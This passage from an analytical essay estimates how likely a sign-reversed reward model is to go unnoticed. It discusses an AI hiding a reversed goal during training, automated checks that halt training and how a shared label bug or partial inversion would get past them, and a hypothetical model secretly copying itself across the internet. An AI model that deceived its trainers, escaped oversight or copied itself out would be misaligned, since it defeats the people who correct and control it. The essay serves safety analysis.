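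Another reassuring argument from 2020 concerned deception. Anirandis had asked the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah whether a reversed AI might behave well during training and turn on people afterwards. Anirandis later summarised Shah as answering that this could plausibly happen only if the system was already clever enough to think of it. That was a good reason to dismiss the idea in 2020, because a system learning from nothing would reveal its reversed goal long before it could plan to hide it. The reason is weaker for a model that is already capable when it enters the last stage of training.

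Monitoring, by contrast, has improved. Nobody was awake to stop the 2019 run, but a developer today can have software test a model throughout training and halt the run automatically. A small test is enough to catch a full reversal. On 100 pairs of answers whose order people have checked, a reward model that normally gets 75% right would get only about 25 right if its sign flipped. A rule that stops training whenever the model gets fewer than half right would miss the reversal less than once in ten million times, assuming that the pairs are independent.

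In practice the check is more likely to fail because the same fault affects both the training data and the test. If one script loads both sets of labels in the wrong order, the reversed reward model gets a normal score. The check is also nearly useless against partial inversion. A reward model whose judgements are reversed on a quarter of topics, such as children's doses, would still get about 62 of the 100 pairs right.

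The last factor also depends on someone stopping the system after noticing the problem. During a training run, this means ending one job. After release, when Gwern's database error would occur, it is more complicated. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* imagines an engineer at OpenAI discovering that GPT-4 is secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet. The engineer would have to shut down ChatGPT and several separate services for programmers, perhaps dozens of systems in data centres around the world. Microsoft was also running its own copies.

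Starting from capable models makes the events in the second and third rows of the table more likely, but each probability was already 1 in 10 and can't exceed 1, so together they can raise the product at most a hundredfold. If developers run even a crude check on the sign with independent data, the chance that nobody notices a complete reversal during training could fall by much more than a factor of 100. There is little reason to think the chance of missing a partial reversal, or one that happens after release, has fallen nearly as far.
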